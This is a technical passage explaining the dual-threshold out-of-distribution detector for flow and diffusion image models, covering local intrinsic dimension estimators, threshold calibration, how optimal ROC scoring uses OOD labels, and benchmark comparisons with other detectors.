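For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues adapt an estimator that Stanczuk and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on the score pointing back towards the manifold at low noise levels. Suppose the data lie on a circle and we move a point slightly off it. The density rises steeply towards the circle and hardly changes along it, so the score points almost exactly along the radius. In higher dimensions, the scores at many slightly displaced points cover all *d* − LID directions that lead off the manifold.

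The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the image, and repeat this *k* times from the same starting image.
2. Compute the score at each of the *k* noisy images.
3. Put the scores side by side as the columns of a matrix *S* with *d* rows.
4. Count the singular values of *S* above a cutoff τ and subtract the count from *d*.

As a formula,

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}_{\text{diffusion}}(x) = d - \#\{\,i : \sigma_i(S) > \tau\,\}$$

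The number of copies *k* has to exceed *d*, because fewer vectors might not cover every direction off the manifold.

The sheet shows why the singular values fall into two groups. After noise of standard deviation *s*, the score in a direction of width σᵢ has a typical size of *s*/(σᵢ² + *s*²). With *s* = 10⁻⁵, this is 10⁵ in the thin direction and 10⁻⁵ in each wide one. One singular value is therefore much larger than the other two, and the LID is 3 − 1 = 2. Large singular values mark thin directions here, but wide ones in a flow. A real diffusion model never has such a clean gap, because the density also varies along the manifold and the network makes errors. *S* therefore usually has full rank, so this method also needs a cutoff.

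Stanczuk and colleagues designed the method for variance-exploding diffusion models, which add increasing noise to the image without rescaling it. Kamkari and colleagues use variance-preserving models, which also scale down the image's pixel values as the noise grows, so that the overall variance stays roughly constant. To account for this scaling, they add half of the noisy image to each score. They call this change ad hoc and report that it makes little difference. That makes sense, because the noisy copies are nearly identical, so the change adds nearly the same vector to every column of the score matrix. Adding exactly the same vector to every column would change the matrix's rank by at most 1.

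Variance-preserving models gave better detection. The table shows the AUROC with likelihood alone and with the dual threshold.

| Task | Exploding, likelihood | Exploding, dual | Preserving, likelihood | Preserving, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.211 | 0.899 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.088 | 0.855 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
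| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Kamkari and colleagues suspect that variance-exploding models give less accurate likelihoods, either because their final noise distribution matches the assumed Gaussian less closely or because their inputs vary so much in scale. But the variance-exploding model has the better likelihood scores on both CIFAR-10 tasks, so the LID estimates are the more probable cause. Setting the likelihood threshold very low reduces the dual threshold to LID alone, so on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, LID alone can't score above 0.855 with the variance-exploding model, compared with 0.944 with the variance-preserving model.

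### What the estimates cost

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072, and measuring the local intrinsic dimension takes more than *d* evaluations of the diffusion network. Osada gives the usual number as about four times *d*, or roughly 12,000. For a test set of 10,000 images, even the minimum is over 30 million evaluations. Each image then requires a singular value decomposition of a matrix with 3,072 rows, and the computation for this step grows with the cube of *d*. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples *d*, which multiplies that computation by 64.

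The flow estimator has the same difficulty. Its layers have triangular Jacobians, which make the determinant quick to compute but not the singular values of the whole network. Computing those requires building the full 3,072 by 3,072 Jacobian and decomposing it for every image.

### Setting the cutoff

No single value of τ worked well on every dataset. Choosing the value that best separates known OOD images would defeat the purpose of the detector, so Kamkari and colleagues set τ from the training data alone. They first estimated the average LID of the training images, which do have neighbours, using the LPCA implementation in *Scikit-dimension* (2021), a software package of intrinsic dimension estimators. They then adjusted τ until the model's average LID on 80 randomly chosen training images matched the LPCA average, and used that τ for every test image.

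The adjustment is a binary search with 50 steps, starting from the range 0 to 10¹⁰. The paper gives one rule for both kinds of model: raise τ when the model's average LID is too low, and lower it otherwise. This is right for diffusion models, where a higher cutoff means fewer directions to subtract from *d*. It is backwards for flows, because raising the cutoff leaves fewer directions to count. With a flow, the stated rule would keep raising τ until every image had an LID of 0, making LID useless for detection. The flow results show that this didn't happen, so the error is presumably in the description and not in the code. The paper also states that too small a τ gives the ambient dimension and too large a τ gives 0, which is true of flows but has to be reversed for diffusion models.

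Calibration matters a great deal for one of the four tasks that Kamkari and colleagues tried with flows, and very little for the others.

| Cutoff | Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.987 |
| τ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.737 | 0.987 |
| Calibrated with LPCA | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.987 |

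On the two tasks where the OOD images are more complex, likelihood alone reaches the scores shown, so tuning τ does not improve them. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, raising τ 450,000-fold, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, hardly changes the score, but calibrating τ adds about 0.2. Both fixed values of τ were probably too low. If nearly every singular value is above τ, the count is close to *d* for images from both datasets.

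### Checks on data of known dimension

Nobody knows the true LID of a photograph, so Kamkari and colleagues tested their estimators on synthetic data, starting with the lollipop. With a calibrated τ, both the flow and the diffusion model gave mostly correct estimates for the candy, the stick and the isolated point. The errors were near the edges of each part, where the correct dimension is debatable.

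The second test used five datasets in 800 dimensions, with true dimensions of 50, 80, 100, 160 and 200. For the first dataset, the team drew 10,000 points from a 50-dimensional Gaussian and copied each coordinate 16 times. They made the others the same way with fewer copies. They trained a flow and a diffusion model on each dataset and varied τ. The estimates levelled off at the true dimension over a range of τ values, and the LPCA average fell on this plateau, so calibration would have picked a good τ.

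These tests are fairly easy. The 800-dimensional sets are flat, and every point in a set has the same LID, so an estimator can pass without being able to rank points. The lollipop requires ranking, but only in two dimensions. All the test points also came from the training distribution, whereas the detector has to estimate LID at images far from it.

Osada's tests are harder because they include curved manifolds, mixtures of several dimensions, and data with 3,072 ambient dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. The table gives the average absolute error of four estimators: LPCA, the score-rank method of Stanczuk and colleagues, and the newer FLIPD and LHSD.

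| True dimension, shape and ambient dimension | LPCA | Score rank | FLIPD | LHSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 and 90, flat, in 100 | 31.59 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 1.64 |
| 900, flat, in 3,072 | 891.00 | 2,171.00 | 7.78 | 11.53 |
| 900, curved, in 3,072 | 891.00 | 2,171.00 | 782.50 | 18.79 |
| 10, 80 and 200, curved, in 3,072 | 73.53 | 2,985.80 | 1,240.89 | 5.19 |

An error of 2,171 on a 900-dimensional manifold means the score-rank method returned 3,071, almost the full ambient dimension. Osada doesn't report calibrating the method's cutoff against LPCA, so the version in the detector might do better. But LPCA was also far off in these tests, although it was accurate on Kamkari and colleagues' 800-dimensional sets. The number of neighbours, the variance threshold or the data could explain the difference. Matching the LPCA average on real photographs therefore gives a usable τ, but not necessarily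 the right dimension.

### FLIPD

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, replaced the matrix of scores with a formula. Their estimator, FLIPD, is short for Fokker–Planck LID, after the equation that describes how a density changes as noise is added. It builds on the smoothing result, by which the log-density of noisy data changes at a rate of LID − *d* per unit of log *s*. LIDL estimates this rate by training several flows on data with different amounts of noise and fitting a line through their log-densities. FLIPD gets it from a single diffusion model at a single noise level. With ρₛ again standing for the noisy density,

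$$\text{LID}(x) \approx d + s^2\left(\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 \log \rho_s(x) + \|\nabla \log \rho_s(x)\|^2\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the divergence of the score (the trace of its Jacobian), which measures how strongly the scores around *x* point inwards. The second term is the squared length of the score.

At the centre of a Gaussian, the score is zero, so the estimate depends only on the score's divergence. Each direction much thinner than the noise contributes −1/*s*² to the divergence, and each much wider direction contributes almost nothing. Multiplying the divergence by *s*² and adding *d* therefore subtracts 1 from *d* for each thin direction, which leaves the number of wide directions.

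The score-length term matters for inputs that lie off the manifold. If *x* is a distance *r* from a flat manifold, the score has length *r*/*s*², and the term adds *r*²/*s*² to the estimate. The LID estimate for an image ten noise standard deviations off the manifold is therefore too high by 100. Tempczyk and colleagues (2025) find a similar upward bias at points on the manifold where the density is low, and advise trusting estimates there less. In a dual-threshold detector this bias would often be harmless, since the likelihood threshold should reject low-density inputs anyway. Images of house numbers have high density under a CIFAR-10 model, so low density, at least, should not inflate their estimates.

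FLIPD needs no singular value decomposition. It can estimate the score's divergence by multiplying the score's Jacobian by a random vector, taking the inner product with the same vector, and averaging over a few such vectors. Kamkari and colleagues report that a single such product is enough to compare the complexity of images with about a million dimensions under Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. The estimates also correlate strongly with PNG file size.

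Estimating the divergence with random vectors is faster than computing it exactly, but it can be inaccurate. Osada tested FLIPD on data with a true dimension of at most 3 in a 784-dimensional space. Computing the divergence exactly took about 120 seconds. Using eight random vectors took 1.3 seconds, but the average error rose above 12.9.

*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* reports that FLIPD ranked points perfectly by LID on every synthetic dataset, while the other model-based methods, including the score-rank estimator, ranked them poorly. This is a direct reason to expect FLIPD to make a better detector than that estimator. FLIPD also has no τ to set, but it still requires choosing a noise level. For a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional components in an 800-dimensional space, the average error was 39.5 at a fixed noise level and 14.3 when the level was chosen automatically. On the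 lollipop dataset, the fixed level gave the lower error, 0.14 compared with 0.42.

The original proof that FLIPD is correct covered only flat manifolds. A 2025 proof by Leung and colleagues removes this restriction, but it applies to FLIPD only if the score is exact, the noise shrinks to zero and *x* lies on the manifold. The proof therefore justifies the formula but guarantees little about a trained network at a practical noise level, and even less about an OOD image, which may lie slightly off the model's manifold.

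### Filtering out the thin directions

Osada's estimator, Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD), addresses FLIPD's weakness when there are many thin directions. It uses the Hessian of −log ρₛ, which is the score's Jacobian with the sign reversed. The eigenvalues of this matrix are close to 1/*s*² in thin directions and close to 0 in wide ones. FLIPD adds them all up, so small errors in thousands of thin directions can swamp the count of wide ones. LHSD first passes each eigenvalue λ through a filter,

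$$f(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + (|\lambda|/\kappa)^4}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.1}{s^2}$$

and then adds up the results. A wide direction counts as nearly 1. A thin direction has an eigenvalue of about 10κ, so it counts as 0.0001, and 3,000 thin directions together add only 0.3 to the estimate. If the network underestimated all 3,000 of those eigenvalues by 10%, FLIPD's estimate would be off by 300. LHSD's thin directions would still add less than 0.5.

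LHSD avoids the slow computation of 3,072 eigenvalues per image by approximating the filtered sum from products of the Hessian with a few random vectors. It needs 16 to 40 of these products per image, compared with 3,072 for an exact FLIPD estimate. On the 784-dimensional data, the fastest setting took about half a second.

The filter works only if there is a clear gap between the two groups of eigenvalues and κ falls inside it. Osada found such a gap in all the synthetic datasets at suitable noise levels, and proposes choosing the level at which the fewest eigenvalues lie near κ. For real images, the paper leaves open whether a trained model reproduces the true eigenvalues well enough. Images with plain backgrounds get the lowest estimates and cluttered images the highest, a plausible ordering that doesn't confirm the numbers themselves. A more specific test took images generated by a CIFAR-10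 diffusion model and compared near-copies of training images with other generated images of similar PNG size. LHSD gave the near-copies clearly lower LIDs, with an AUROC of 0.9987, so it measures something other than file size.

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* proposes a method that needs even less computation. It shows that LID is a lower bound on the loss used to train diffusion models. Roughly, a network can detect noise that pushes an image off the manifold, but not noise that moves it along the manifold to another plausible image. The remaining error therefore grows with the number of directions along the manifold.

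### Does the detector need accurate values?

Kamkari and colleagues caution that the score-rank method gives very different values from established estimators on image datasets. Such disagreement is common. *Scikit-dimension* compares 19 estimators and notes that their values differ because each relies on a different property of the data. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) finds that accuracy on simple manifolds doesn't carry over to other kinds of data, and that leading methods fail on test cases designed to be difficult.

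Kamkari and colleagues argue that the detector probably works despite this because it uses only the ranking of images by LID. An estimator that doubled every value would detect OOD images equally well. But changing τ can change the ranking, as the jump from about 0.73 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN shows. τ is the cutoff that decides which directions count, so the detector still needs a τ that ranks the images usefully.

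Kamkari and colleagues expect that better LID estimates for diffusion models will improve detection, but the newer estimators seem to be untested in the dual-threshold detector. When they present FLIPD, they list OOD detection as a use of LID and cite only the earlier detector for it. Osada also lists OOD detection as an application, but none of the six experiments in the main text covers it. FLIPD or LHSD would certainly reduce the computation the detector needs, but it is less certain that either would separate house numbers from photographs better than the calibrated score-rank method, which reaches 0.944.

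## How does the dual-threshold detector decide, and how is it scored?

The dual-threshold detector accepts an image only if both its log-likelihood and its estimated LID are high enough. Kamkari and colleagues score it by the best results that any pair of thresholds achieves on labelled test images. The published scores are therefore an upper limit on what the detector can achieve when someone has to choose the thresholds without OOD data.

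The detector needs a trained model and two thresholds, ψ_L for the log-likelihood and ψ_LID for the LID. For each image *x* it follows three steps:

1. Compute log *p*(*x*). If it is below ψ_L, call the image OOD.
2. Otherwise estimate the LID of *x*. If it is below ψ_LID, call the image OOD.
3. Otherwise accept the image as in-distribution.

An image that fails step 1 has low density, while one that fails step 2 has high density that extends in few directions. In both cases Kamkari and colleagues conclude that the model places negligible probability mass around the image. The ordinary likelihood detector has only step 1, so the two detectors disagree only about images with high likelihood and low LID.

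Checking the likelihood first doesn't change any decision, but it can save computation, because an image that fails that check doesn't need the LID estimate. For the diffusion model, the likelihood takes 25 solver steps with 25 random vectors each, or 625 products with the score's Jacobian. The LID estimate for a colour image takes over 3,072 network evaluations.

### Noise, a digit and a shirt

Kamkari illustrates the rule with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and three kinds of input.

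Pure noise fails step 1 because its likelihood is very low. A detector using LID alone would probably accept it, since noise varies in almost every direction and LID estimates tend to be too high for points off the model's manifold.

An MNIST digit easily passes step 1 because the flow gives a digit a higher likelihood than a garment in about 93% of comparisons. But the digit also has a lower estimated LID than a garment in about 95% of comparisons, so it usually fails step 2.

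A shirt normally passes both steps, so the detector accepts it. Mistakes are most likely with unusual garments. A very plain T-shirt might have a LID as low as a digit's, and a coat with a busy pattern might have too low a likelihood.

### Two thresholds or one weighted sum?

On a plot with log-likelihood on the horizontal axis and LID on the vertical axis, the detector accepts every image above one horizontal line and to the right of one vertical line.

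The mass formula suggests a different shape. The logarithm of the mass around a point is roughly log *p*(*x*) plus the LID times log(*R*/ε), so one could instead accept an image when

$$\log p(x) + \lambda\,\text{LID}(x)$$

exceeds a single cutoff, with λ = log(*R*/ε). The boundary is then a sloping line, and a high enough density can make up for a low LID.

The table compares the two rules on made-up numbers for a model of clothing. Each rule is as strict as it can be while still accepting all three garments. The dual-threshold rule therefore requires a log-likelihood of at least 1,600 and a LID of at least 50.

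| Input | Log-likelihood | LID | Two thresholds | Sum, λ = 3 | Sum, λ = 5 | Sum, λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 2,000 | 100 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Plain T-shirt | 2,350 | 50 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Patterned coat | 1,600 | 190 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Digit | 2,300 | 30 | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Noise | −1,500 | 700 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
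| Scribble | 1,750 | 65 | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The two thresholds wrongly accept the scribble, which scores poorly on both measures but is not the worst on either. Raising the LID threshold enough to exclude it would also exclude the plain T-shirt. The sum with λ = 5 avoids this problem because the T-shirt's high density compensates for its low LID, while the scribble's density is too low to do the same.

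The sum makes worse mistakes when λ is wrong. If λ is too small, likelihood dominates and the detector accepts the digit; if it is too large, LID dominates and the detector accepts the noise. In this example λ has to lie between about 4.4 and 5.8, and finding that range requires knowing about the digit and the noise. The mass formula doesn't help, because nobody knows the right *R* and ε for a trained network. The two thresholds don't require weighting dimension against density, so a high LID estimate alone can't get noise accepted.

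Kamkari and colleagues raise a similar objection to the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues and the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, which both add a correction to the log-likelihood. When Kamkari and colleagues varied the correction's weight, values that helped with simpler OOD images hurt with more complex ones.

### The optimal ROC curve

A detector with one threshold has an ordinary ROC curve, with one detection rate for each false-alarm rate. With two thresholds, the same false-alarm rate can have many detection rates, so the possible results fill a region instead of a curve. For example, a 5% false-alarm rate could come from a strict likelihood threshold and a loose LID threshold, from the reverse, or from many settings in between.

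Kamkari and colleagues report the area under the upper edge of this region. They take the idea from *On the consistent estimation of optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve* (2022), in which Liu and Zhu define an optimal ROC curve for any set of classifiers. One classifier dominates another if it detects at least as much with no more false alarms, and is better on at least one of these measures. The optimal curve consists of the results of the classifiers that no other classifier in the set dominates.

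To compute the curve, Kamkari and colleagues place candidate thresholds just above and just below the values observed in the test images. The number of threshold pairs grows with the square of the number of images. With one candidate per value, 20,000 images with distinct values would already give 400 million pairs. They therefore try a subset of 500,000 pairs, keep the undominated results and join them into a stepped curve. Using a subset can only lower the area under the curve, and they report that the area quickly settles as the subset grows.

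Kamkari and colleagues still call the result an AUROC, but it no longer has the usual probability interpretation because the dual-threshold detector doesn't give each image a single score to compare.

When the threshold on one measure is very low, the other measure alone decides the result. The optimal curve therefore also can't do worse than the better single measure, apart from small losses from trying only some of the threshold pairs. In four tasks where Kamkari and colleagues report each measure separately, the flow's dual-threshold score equals the better of the two single-measure scores.

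| Flow | Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| LID alone | 0.951 | 0.006 | 0.936 | 0.014 |
| Dual threshold | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.987 |

The diffusion model shows the same pattern on all four tasks, so combining the two measures adds nothing within any one of these tasks. The combination helps by letting one method handle both cases, using LID when the OOD images are simpler and likelihood when they are more complex. But the published scores rely on the OOD labels to choose which measure to use.

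### How the labels enter

To see how this happens, suppose a detector has four garments as in-distribution data and might be given either digits or photographs as OOD data.

| Image | Log-likelihood | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Garment A | 2 | 9 |
| Garment B | 4 | 7 |
| Garment C | 6 | 5 |
| Garment D | 8 | 2 |
| Two digits | 7 and 9 | 3 and 3 |
| Two photographs | 3 and 3 | 8 and 9 |

Three settings matter here:

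| Rule | Garments wrongly rejected | Digits caught | Photographs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject LID below 4 | 1 of 4 (D) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reject log-likelihood below 4 | 1 of 4 (A) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reject either | 2 of 4 (A and D) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 25%, the optimal curve for digits uses the LID rule, and the optimal curve for photographs uses the likelihood rule. Both curves reach a detection rate of 100% and have an area of 0.75. But there is no way to tell from the four garments alone which rule to use. Someone who picks one in advance will catch every outlier or none, depending on whether the outliers are digits or photographs. Using both rules catches every outlier but also rejects half the garments.

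An ordinary AUROC needs labels too, but only to measure the detection rate. With one threshold, the in-distribution images alone determine the value that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. With two thresholds, many pairs give 5%, and finding the best one requires knowing how many OOD images each pair catches. Liu and Zhu can do this because they study ordinary classification with labelled examples of both classes, but it is a problem for a detector meant to work without OOD examples. Kamkari and colleagues themselves say that one can't simply train a classifier on likelihood and LID, because OOD points are unavailable when designing the detector.

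The competing methods also get some help from the labels, because Kamkari and colleagues report the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio with the best weight they found. However, a weighted sum uses one weight for its whole curve, while the dual threshold can use a different pair of thresholds at every point.

### Choosing thresholds without OOD data

A user of the detector has to fix both thresholds, ψ_L and ψ_LID, in advance. Kamkari and colleagues set the singular-value cutoff τ from training images alone, and a user can set the two thresholds similarly.

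To wrongly reject at most 5% of in-distribution images, we can set the thresholds using images from the same source as the training data that the model didn't train on. Training images could make the likelihood threshold too strict, because a network may give them unusually high likelihoods. We set ψ_L so that 2.5% of the held-out images have likelihoods below it, and ψ_LID so that 2.5% have LIDs below it. The false-alarm rate is then 2.5% if the same images fail both tests, 5% if no image fails both, and 1 − 0.975², or 4.9%, if the tests are independent.

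For likelihood and LID, the rate is probably close to 5%, because few images should be near the bottom on both measures. Plain images tend to have high likelihood and low LID, and busy images tend to have the reverse.

Splitting the false-alarm allowance between two tests reduces detection, because only one of them is useful on a given task. We can roughly estimate the loss from the published AUROCs if we assume that each measure follows bell curves of equal width for in-distribution and OOD images. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, LID alone would then catch about 69% of SVHN images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 58% at 2.5%. The likelihood test would use the other 2.5% and catch almost none. On SVHN vs. CIFAR-10, where likelihood is the useful test, detection would fall from about 93% to 88%. These losses matter, but they are small compared with the failure of a plain likelihood threshold on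 CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN.

The accuracy of the thresholds also depends on the size of the held-out sample. With 1,000 images, only 25 fall below each threshold, and chance alone would typically move each test's true false-alarm rate by about half a percentage point. LID estimates are whole numbers, so several images may tie at the threshold and make an exact 2.5% cut impossible.

Another option is to set the combined false-alarm rate directly. For each measure, the detector finds the share of held-out images that score lower than the test image, and it keeps the smaller of the two shares. It rejects the image if this number is in the lowest 5% of the values for held-out images. The accepted region is still a rectangle, but its two edges now move together, so each image has a single score and the detector has an ordinary ROC curve. In the garment example, the area under this curve is 0.5 for digits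 and for photographs, compared with 0.75 for the optimal curve. The gap is so large partly because there are only four garments.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to combine likelihoods from several image encoders, with the cutoff at the lowest 5% of held-out in-distribution images. The classical theory behind the rule assumes independent tests, but Bhuyan's encoders are moderately correlated, and likelihood and LID aren't independent either. However, a cutoff taken from the combined scores of held-out images accounts for this dependence, so the false-alarm rate should still be about right.

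A weighted sum can also work without OOD data. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) rescale two scores from a diffusion model to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution images, then add them with a weight also chosen from in-distribution images. Like Kamkari and colleagues, both 2026 papers report AUROCs, but their methods fix how to combine the scores before using any OOD images, so their AUROCs describe detectors that someone could build without OOD data.

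Kamkari and colleagues don't report how their detector performs with thresholds fixed in advance, and neither 2026 paper does either. Bhuyan compares the dual threshold with other detectors only by quoting its published AUROCs. The comparison also gives the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate for many of the other methods, but not for the dual threshold.

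## How well does the detector work?

The dual-threshold detector scores above 0.9 on most of the tasks where likelihood fails worst, and it keeps likelihood's high scores when the OOD images are more complex than the training images. It does much worse on some other pairs of datasets, scoring only about 0.65 at telling photographs of animals and vehicles from photographs of faces. Much of its lead over plain likelihood comes from Kamkari and colleagues' scoring method, which would help other two-threshold rules just as much.

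### The experiment

Kamkari and colleagues trained one flow and one diffusion model on each of four greyscale datasets (Fashion-MNIST, MNIST, EMNIST and Omniglot) and five colour ones (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA and Tiny ImageNet). Training took about seven hours of GPU time per flow and four per diffusion model. They then tested each model against every other dataset in its group, giving 12 greyscale tasks and 20 colour tasks.

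All the flow-based detectors in the comparison use the same trained flow, and all the diffusion-based ones use the same diffusion model. Within each group, differences in score therefore come from the detection rule and any extra information it uses, not from the quality of the underlying model. But each score comes from a single trained model, so the results don't show how much retraining would change the scores.

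The table gives the AUROC on the eight main tasks, plus CelebA vs. SVHN.

| Task | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
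| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN vs. CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs. SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |

Across the eight main tasks, the second threshold raises the flow's average from 0.55 to 0.91 and the diffusion model's from 0.70 to 0.93. Nearly all of the gain comes from models trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CelebA vs. SVHN, likelihood alone fails badly with both kinds of model, but the dual threshold works much better with the flow than with the diffusion model.

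The score of about 0.65 on CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA is better than chance but of little practical use. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.655 means the detector catches about one face in seven at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Across the full set of 32 tasks, likelihood scores below 0.5 in 24 cases, counting the flow and the diffusion model separately. The dual threshold raises the score above 0.9 in nine of these, all with SVHN house numbers or MNIST digits as the OOD images. In twelve others, the score stays below 0.7. Six of those involve two collections of similar photographs, where a low score is less surprising, and four involve CelebA faces. The other two are Fashion-MNIST vs. EMNIST, with 0.596 for the flow and 0.568 for the diffusion model. The detector mostly misses these handwritten letters, even though they look as different from clothing as the handwritten digits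 it catches.

### Comparison with other flow-based detectors

Kamkari and colleagues compared the dual threshold with three other ways of using the same flow. Two of these are the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, which also needs image compressors, and the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, which also needs a second flow trained on perturbed images.

The third uses only the flow and measures the length of the gradient of the log-density at the image, as Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2020. A long gradient means the density changes quickly nearby, which suggests the image is in a narrow region with little mass.

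| Task | Dual threshold | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.156 |
| MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.722 | 0.444 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.951 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.639 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.936 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | 0.655 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.433 |
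| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.200 |
| SVHN vs. CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.080 |

The dual threshold beats the likelihood ratio and the gradient norm on all eight tasks. It beats the complexity correction on seven and loses on Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot.

The complexity correction did much better in its original paper. Serrà and colleagues used Glow and the FLIF compressor and report scores of 0.998 on Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST, 1.000 on Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot, 0.950 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN and 0.863 on CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA. All four are higher than the dual threshold's scores with either model.

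The comparison isn't direct, because the flows and some of the images differ. On CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA, for example, likelihood alone scores 0.621 with the earlier paper's Glow but 0.391 with the newer flow, and the two papers crop the faces differently. The complexity correction's score also depends heavily on the compressor. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, it scores 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000, but on Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST it scores 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Kamkari and colleagues found no official code, so they wrote their own version of the correction, which uses the smallest of three compressed files for each image. Their results show that the dual threshold makes better use of the newer flow, but not that it beats the complexity correction in general.

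### Why the corrections fail on more complex images

Likelihood alone works almost perfectly for models trained on SVHN, and both corrections make detection worse. On SVHN vs. CelebA, the score falls from 0.996 to 0.639 with the complexity correction and to 0.099 with the likelihood ratio. Kamkari and colleagues call this a new finding and suggest that others missed it because they often left these tasks out as too easy.

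Both methods compute a score of the form

$$\log p(x) + \lambda\,m(x)$$

where *m* is the size of the compressed file, or the negative of the second flow's log-likelihood. In either case *m* is usually larger for complex images. When the OOD images are simple, they get a smaller bonus than the training data, which offsets their inflated likelihood. When the OOD images are complex they get a larger bonus, which offsets the low likelihood that would have given them away.

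Suppose a flow trained on house numbers needs 2.1 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.0 for a photograph, so plain likelihood easily rejects the photograph. If a general compressor needs 3.4 bits for the house number and 5.4 for the photograph, the corrected scores (compressor bits minus flow bits) are 1.3 and 1.4, and the photograph now scores as more familiar than the house number. These figures are made up, but such a result is plausible. The flow learns general rules about neighbouring pixels, and if it uses them better than the compressor does, it can save more bits on a photograph, which takes more bits to begin with.

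The correction sometimes works on complex images. Serrà and colleagues found that it raised the score of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.609 to 0.931 against traffic signs, which have a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. But they trained models only on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so they did not test models trained on SVHN, which had the largest losses in the later study.

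Other work has found the same weakness in a wider range of detectors. *Resultant* (2024) analyses several major unsupervised detectors and finds that none is explicitly guaranteed to improve on likelihood, so they can do worse than likelihood on tasks it handles well. Kim and Yoon note that likelihood-based scores often degrade when the OOD data have either lower or higher entropy than the training data.

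The dual threshold avoids such losses partly because of how it is scored. Kamkari and colleagues write that they report each correction at its best weight λ, but they can't have chosen λ separately for each task with zero allowed. Setting λ = 0 gives plain likelihood, which scores 0.987 on SVHN vs. CIFAR-10, above the reported 0.771. The dual threshold's scoring does adapt to each task, because its optimal curve can ignore whichever threshold doesn't help. If λ were also chosen for each task, with zero allowed, the complexity correction would average at least 0.88 over the eight tasks instead of 0.80. The dual threshold averages 0.91.

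### Comparison with diffusion-based detectors

Graham and colleagues introduced the strongest diffusion-based competitor in 2023. It adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the result and the original. The error should be lower for familiar images. Part of the comparison uses LPIPS, a separately trained network that measures how similar two images look, so the method relies on information from outside the diffusion model.

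The other two diffusion-based methods are the likelihood ratio from *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* and the length of the score vector, the diffusion version of the gradient norm. Kamkari and colleagues had to adapt the likelihood ratio to their type of diffusion model, which they say explains why its results differ from the published ones.

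They also included the normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model that Yoon and colleagues designed in 2021 specifically for OOD detection. It assigns each image an energy that is lower where the density is higher. It detects OOD images well, in exchange for lower quality in the images it generates.

| Task | Dual threshold | Reconstruction | Likelihood ratio | Score norm | Normalized autoencoder |
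|---|---|---|---|---|---|
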